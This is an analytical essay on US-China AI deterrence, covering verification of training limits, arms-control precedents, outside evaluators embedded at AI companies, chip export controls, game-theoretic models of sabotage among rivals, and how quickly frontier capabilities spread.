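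Whether the exposure is harmful depends partly on the strategy. MAIM requires data centres to stay vulnerable, so a supporter might welcome the exposure. Mazarr's plan to hide and disperse AI facilities would be much harder to combine with full declarations. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres housed in shipping containers, which inspectors could approve before the owner moved them to a secret location. Monitoring would have to continue after the move without revealing where the data centre is, and nobody has yet worked out whether that is possible.

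### What arms control suggests

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban would have needed inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and the American government wanted seven. The numbers reflected how much doubt each government would tolerate and how much spying it would risk. As Daley points out, neither came from a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed that year banned tests everywhere except underground.

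An AI agreement might similarly limit the biggest training runs but not research or smaller sites. That could still be worthwhile, but underground testing went on for decades after 1963, and a partial AI agreement would likewise push development towards whatever it left out. But better verification can widen the range of possible agreements. Harack and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which new ways of checking missiles helped make possible.

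Daley doubts that better technology alone will solve the problem for AI. Analysis that makes cheating easier to detect will also reveal more secrets from the same records. The inspected state may respond by releasing less, leaving more doubt that opponents at home can use to demand more intrusive checks. Tests that disclose just a verdict would weaken this effect, but only if both governments trusted the hardware that ran them.

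Others doubt that the two sides want the same thing. An essay from NIPP, an American defence think tank, asserts that China strongly favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat while the United States obeys. This fits poorly with the 2024 talks in Geneva, where the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap. If each side suspects that the other proposes limits only to gain an advantage, both have reason to demand good verification, but the same suspicion makes every inspection look like spying.

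Chinese attitudes toward AI risk may be changing. Seth Center, who led the American side at the Geneva talks, told NPR that more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously and that China's leaders discuss them more openly (WVIA, *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*, 2026). He also thinks China might use an American slowdown to push its own models around the world.

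Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed leading arms control negotiators for a post titled "Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty". On a podcast with Liron Shapira in October 2026, Jeremie Harris called a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. He also said the United States lacks the technology to confirm with confidence that China has stopped.

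The Senate is less of an obstacle than this suggests. In 1972 the United States limited its long-range missiles through an agreement that needed only simple majorities in both houses of Congress, and in 2015 it joined the Iran nuclear deal without a Senate ratification vote. But such agreements may not last. President Trump abandoned the Iran deal three years later, and a Chinese government that had given up its largest training runs would want something more durable.

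The Harris brothers expect a deadly AI accident to bring Trump and Xi together eventually. Tianjiao Jiang, who proposed the military hotline for AI incidents, likewise told The Economist that concrete steps might need "some accident or crisis", according to the Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban missile crisis and the September 2001 attacks both led to fairly rapid cooperation. A disaster could change political opinion within weeks, but secure monitoring hardware would take longer to produce. Governments that had not prepared would have to rely mainly on interviews, whistleblowers and in-person inspections.

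### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

American companies have begun to let outsiders work inside their offices. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require narrow redactions, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks.

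OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. They can use some of the same unreleased models, training data and source code as OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo has six people there for four months. It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

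Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen their access over time.

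These arrangements show that a frontier developer can admit outside investigators without giving up its secrets to the public. They are much weaker evidence that it could admit investigators from a rival government. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, these evaluators come by agreement with companies that chose them. Even METR may not see the details of Anthropic's model architecture. A treaty inspector might need some of those details, because the number of operations in a training run depends on the model's size and design. Interviewing staff from an approved list would also be much less useful to an inspector, since a company hiding a forbidden run could leave off anyone who knew about it.

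## How the small number of developers changes deterrence

Very few organisations can build frontier AI models, so METR can observe a good part of the frontier by placing staff at two companies. Threatening a handful of developers with sabotage is easier than threatening hundreds, but whether anyone carries out the threat also depends on how many rivals are making it.

### Who can build a frontier model

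Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and hardware, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, all American, as the five developers with the most compute in 2025 and 2026 (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts only three leading frontier developers in the United States, compared with a changing group of dozens in China. The leading Chinese developers include the technology groups Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and the start-ups DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (also called Z.ai).

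According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese companies sometimes get close. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 but had dropped to ninth by mid-September.

Several groups have measured the gap in months. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and writes about AI risk, compares scores across dozens of tests. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* covers a test of one Chinese model by the US government's AI standards centre. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* covers a UK AI Security Institute study of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

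| Source | What it compares with the American frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| 80,000 Hours | The best Chinese models in 2026 | About 6.5 months |
| US government test, in The Decoder | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| UK study, in NDTV | Leading Chinese open-weight models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |

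The American testers think the gap is widening, the British study found that it is shrinking, and an independent index cited by The Decoder shows it holding steady. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months. Successful sabotage could erase a lead of six to nine months.

The gap in compute is much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage at about sixteen to one. About a third of China's compute may be smuggled. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

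Ownership of AI compute is concentrated too. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the global total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent from companies like these.

### Fewer projects to watch, and to stop

With few developers, false alarms are easier to handle. In the earlier example of 1,000 suspected sites, a 10 per cent error rate cast suspicion on 95 innocent ones. Among ten known developers, the same error rate would produce about one false alarm, which analysts could spend months investigating. Much of the evidence is public. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, company statements and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate that the site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

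Watching the known developers could still miss a large project started elsewhere. Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute is probably outside the frontier companies. A government that took over part of this capacity could start such a project without constructing any new buildings.

Messages are also clearer among a few states, because fewer pairs of governments can misread a red line. Two governments form only one pair, compared with ten among five governments. Two governments that expect to deal with each other for years also have more reason to keep their word. Suppose each gets a payoff of 3 a year while both respect a limit on AI, 5 in the year it cheats, and 1 a year after trust breaks down. Cheating gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later year. Keeping the limit is better if the state always thinks the relationship is more than 50% likely to continue for another year.

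Repeated dealings can support limits on ordinary AI competition, and perhaps on the early stages of automated research. They are least effective in the case MAIM's supporters fear most, where cheating could win the whole contest. A state that expected a decisive strategic advantage would not worry about what its rival did the following year.

A saboteur also has to stop every project near the front. If three American companies are only weeks apart, disabling the leader puts another company in the lead. If an attack on any one company has a 50 per cent chance of working, the chance of stopping all three is 12.5 per cent, and the chance of stopping five is about 3 per cent. These figures assume that the attacks succeed or fail independently, but companies that rent from the same cloud provider could go down together. Even so, sabotage is much less likely to stop a country than a single company.

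If a government merged its AI developers into one national project, rivals would find its AI development easier to sabotage. They would also have a single party to bargain with.

### Export controls as denial

AI chips depend on even fewer companies than the models do. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. AI chips also need a special kind of fast memory, which China can't yet make enough of. American rules have barred sales of this memory to China since December 2024, according to 80,000 Hours.

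These restrictions are a form of denial, and the United States is already using them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output will equal about 23 million H100s, so Huawei's will be less than 4 per cent as large. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, that figure could stay around 1 per cent through 2028. Its chips will probably remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

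Export controls differ from a threat of sabotage because they apply whatever China does. In the deterrence formula, they lower China's chance of success and raise its costs, so racing becomes less attractive. But they add nothing to the value of restraint, because China would face the same controls if it stopped training large models. To turn them into deterrence, the United States would have to say what China could do to have them lifted.

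American policy has also been inconsistent. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, according to its *News and Updates*. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. Sales have stayed small, partly because the Chinese government told its companies to hold off on buying them.

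Chinese companies have found other ways to get American computing power. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, though the true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Renting provides even more computing power, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with their training data on suitcases full of hard drives, because sending it over the internet to about 300 rented servers could have taken months. They planned to fly home with the finished model.

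The rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued on 16 November 2026 is aimed at the renting of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere needs a licence if they know the centre will give Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days to get a licence. Most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the buyer is American.

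The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed in the earlier data-centre example, 750 H100s would take about five months to do the computing that went into DeepSeek's R1. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough chips for experiments or a modest model, but far too few for a frontier one. It could also rent from several unconnected data centres, each below the threshold, though splitting one large training run would be slow. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos, so inspectors would have to check that a customer was really running one.

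By early December, the rule had been in force for barely two weeks, too short a time to show results. An earlier case suggests that enforcement can work. After the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. Some of that trade may have moved elsewhere.

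Chip controls can't stop a developer from learning from a rival's model. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Anthropic says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind based on compute alone, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap. If so, blocking distillation could slow Chinese developers as much as taking away three-quarters of their chips.

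But if tighter controls widened the American lead, Chinese leaders would have more reason to fear domination and therefore to consider sabotage. They could also threaten the supply chain, since Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruption in the chip supply as the United States, so carrying out this threat would harm China more than the United States.

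### Why more rivals may mean fewer attacks

MAIM allows any capable state to sabotage a dangerous project. Having more potential saboteurs seems to make an attack more likely. If each of two rivals independently has a 20 per cent chance of acting, the chance that at least one does is 36 per cent (1 − 0.8²). With five rivals, it is 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵).

This calculation assumes that each rival ignores the others. But a state that expects someone else to stop the project may hold back to avoid retaliation. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this problem in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Everyone gains if at least one person acts, but whoever acts ends up worse off than those who leave it to someone else.

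Suppose stopping the project is worth b to each rival, and sabotage costs the saboteur c. A rival that acts pays c for certain, while one that waits loses b only if all the others wait too. If q is the chance that any one rival waits, and there are n rivals, each is indifferent between acting and waiting when

c = b × q^(n − 1)

The chance that nobody acts is then (c/b)^(n/(n − 1)), where c/b is the cost-benefit ratio and n is the number of rivals. With a ratio of 0.3, the chance is 9 per cent for two rivals and 22 per cent for five.

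| Number of rivals | Chance that someone acts, if each has a fixed 20 per cent chance | Each rival's chance of acting in the volunteer's dilemma | Chance that nobody acts in the dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 70% | 9% |
| 5 | 67% | 26% | 22% |
| 10 | 89% | 13% | 26% |

The calculations give opposite answers because only in the second does each rival's chance of acting depend on the number of rivals. In the first, that chance stays at 20 per cent. In the second, it falls from 70 to 26 per cent as the number of rivals grows from two to five, and the extra rivals do not make up for the drop.

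The volunteer's dilemma best fits the fear of losing control, because a runaway system would threaten every state and any one state that sabotaged it would protect them all. The dilemma is less serious when the burden of sabotage is small relative to its benefit. If the burden is a tenth of the benefit, the chance that none of five rivals acts is under 6 per cent, so the problem is less likely to affect covert interference than a missile strike. Real rivals are also unequal. If everyone knows that China has the most to lose and the best hackers, the others may leave the job to China, and China may know that it can't rely on them to act.

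More rivals also mean more chances of a mistake. Suppose each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly attacking a harmless project. A developer that keeps the rules then faces a 10 per cent risk of attack from two rivals, 23 per cent from five and 40 per cent from ten. The extra threats may deter violators, but they also give developers less reason to comply, because compliance is less likely to protect them from attack.

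### A state with little AI to lose

The threat of losing its AI projects does little to deter a state that has hardly any frontier AI. Suppose that sabotaging an American project would spare China and Russia an expected harm of 250 each. If the United States would retaliate by disabling the attacker's own AI projects, and these are worth 300 to China but 20 to Russia, China holds back and Russia attacks. Russia has too little to lose for the word "mutual" in MAIM to describe its position well.

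Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to attack than China. Russia also has less reason to be patient. China can hope to catch up with an American breakthrough within months, but Russia can't unless China shares or publishes its models.

The United States would therefore have to threaten something other than Russia's AI projects to deter Russian sabotage. Offering mutual limits would not help much either, because Russia would have almost nothing to give up and its promise would be worth little to the others. Its hackers could nevertheless disrupt an agreement between the United States and China. Russian leaders might want assurances about their nuclear forces, or a share of the benefits of AI, before they left other countries' projects alone.

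None of this shows that Russia could do lasting damage. A saboteur with little to lose may attack more readily, but it would still have to break into well-defended systems and delay several companies at once.

### Middle powers

Some countries without frontier developers have a strong position in the supply chain. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory. These countries could slow the growth of AI by refusing to sell, without sabotaging anything. But a refusal would do little to a training run already under way, because chips already delivered would keep working. They also rely on the United States for trade and, in some cases, for defence. Malaysia changed its export rules when the United States threatened it, but a smaller country's threat against the United States would be harder to believe.

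The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS), which builds on MAIM, would give such countries a formal role. An international organisation would gather most frontier compute into a few guarded sites and develop advanced AI there. The organisation would at first be structured like the European Coal and Steel Community, which in the 1950s put the heavy industries of recent enemies under a common authority. Member states could use the resulting AI for approved purposes.

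The "multi-sovereign" part concerns enforcement. The organisation could cut off a member that broke the rules. A minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could use remote off-switches to halt a dangerous project, including one run by the organisation itself. In an extreme case, a capable state could still attack a site on its own. France, Britain and the European Union would try to start the coalition, and would announce in advance, in deliberately vague terms, what might lead them to intervene against an AI project outside it.

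Requiring several states to agree would make false alarms much less likely to halt harmless projects. Suppose each of ten members independently has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to halt a dangerous project and a 5 per cent chance of wanting to halt a harmless one. If any member could act alone, they would halt 89 per cent of dangerous projects and 40 per cent of harmless ones. If three had to agree, the figures would fall to 32 per cent and about 1 per cent. Members that shared good evidence would tend to reach the same view, so they would probably halt more than 32 per cent of dangerous projects. A joint decision also spreads the blame, which gives each state less reason to wait for another to act.

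MSADS would let states attack on their own as a last resort, which would bring back some of the risk that the vote removes. It would also be very hard to set up. The United States has most of the world's AI compute and would have to put it under an authority that let other states switch it off. A European coalition could begin without the great powers, but it would then have no off-switches in American or Chinese data centres. It would have to rely on trade, persuasion and warnings of intervention, and a French or British warning to intervene against the United States would be an attempt to compel a much stronger ally. The voting rule is the more promising idea, and states could use it in a less ambitious agreement.

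### Companies between governments

When one state threatens another to deter AI development, it assumes that the other can make its developers stop. In the United States, private companies decide what to train and when. If China threatened to sabotage American AI projects, the American government would have to restrain several competing companies at once.

A company that wanted to avoid sabotage would gain little by stopping alone. If its competitors carried on, China might attack the American industry anyway, and the company that stopped would also have lost its place in the market. Each company can reason this way even if all of them would prefer a general slowdown.

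In 2026 the leaders of several companies publicly supported slowing AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work did not have to wait for one. The Associated Press reported that on 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Whatever the courts decide, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to advise against the coordination that a joint pause would need.

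A government order would avoid that difficulty because it would bind every company at once. But the Trump administration has shown no wish to issue one. Trump opposes anything that would "stifle" the technology, and David Sacks, who has advised him on AI, argued after the release of Kimi K3 against slowing US development with excessive regulation. A foreign government might therefore face companies that say they would slow down together and a president who doesn't want them to, and it would have trouble knowing whom to threaten or whose promise to believe.

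The American government has the means to deter its companies. It can fine them, prosecute their executives or withdraw permits, all without risking a war. It could also forbid the five companies that own most of the compute from renting out chips for certain training runs.

The penalties have to be large and quick enough to deter, though. In February 2026 the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay BIS about $252 million for illegally shipping chip-making machines worth about $126 million to China in 2021 and 2022. The fine was the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods. If a seller keeps half the price as profit, a fine of that size deters it only when the chance of detection is above 25 per cent. The penalty also came more than three years after the last shipment. A developer that expected to reach superintelligence within two years would have little reason to worry about a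 fine that arrived in four, so a law against dangerous training would need to include the power to stop the work immediately.

### How long the capability will stay with few actors

A developer needs far fewer resources to match an earlier frontier model than to build a new one. It can use published methods, better chips and the answers of existing models, and it knows that the goal is achievable. The estimate that China's compute shortage alone would put it 13 months behind implies that, 13 months after an American model appears, matching it takes about a sixteenth of the original compute. If the same relation held for smaller developers, one with a 256th of American compute would be about 26 months behind. It would keep improving, but it would not catch up unless the leaders slowed down.

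Open-weight models spread older capabilities more widely. According to Epoch AI, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag in hacking ability, of six to seven months. In 2025, the group also found that models small enough to run on a home computer matched frontier performance within a year.

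A state gains a decisive advantage only by pulling away from its rivals, so the fear of domination still concerns the few developers at today's frontier. Other dangers arise once a model reaches a certain level of capability, even if a better model exists. For example, a model that can find serious flaws in software is dangerous whoever has it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

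Suppose an American company's model reached a dangerous level of ability in January. On present trends, the best Chinese and open-weight models would reach the same level between May and August, and home computers might run a similar model by the following January. Threats against a handful of developers could prevent this spread only by stopping the first developer or delaying everyone who followed.

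Compute is likely to stay concentrated for longer than knowledge. A downloaded model can write a computer virus on modest hardware, but an intelligence recursion would need a large data centre to run thousands of AIs doing research. Huawei's expected lag suggests that few states will have enough chips for that before 2030, unless the United States sells them chips or much better algorithms make so many chips unnecessary.

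Stealing a model is the only way for a follower to reach today's frontier immediately. But a country with a seventh of the American compute could run only about a seventh as many copies of the stolen model, so it would still not have caught up completely. The American government never enforced its control on exporting the weights of advanced models, and the November rule formally removed it. Protecting the weights is therefore largely up to the companies that hold them, and MAIM's supporters do not want those companies to become impenetrable.

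Publishing a model's weights is harder to deal with than theft, because a thief has reason to keep them secret. Once thousands of people have copied a model from the internet, no government can withdraw it by sabotaging the developer's data centre. States that feared models with a particular level of ability would need to deter their release as well as their training.
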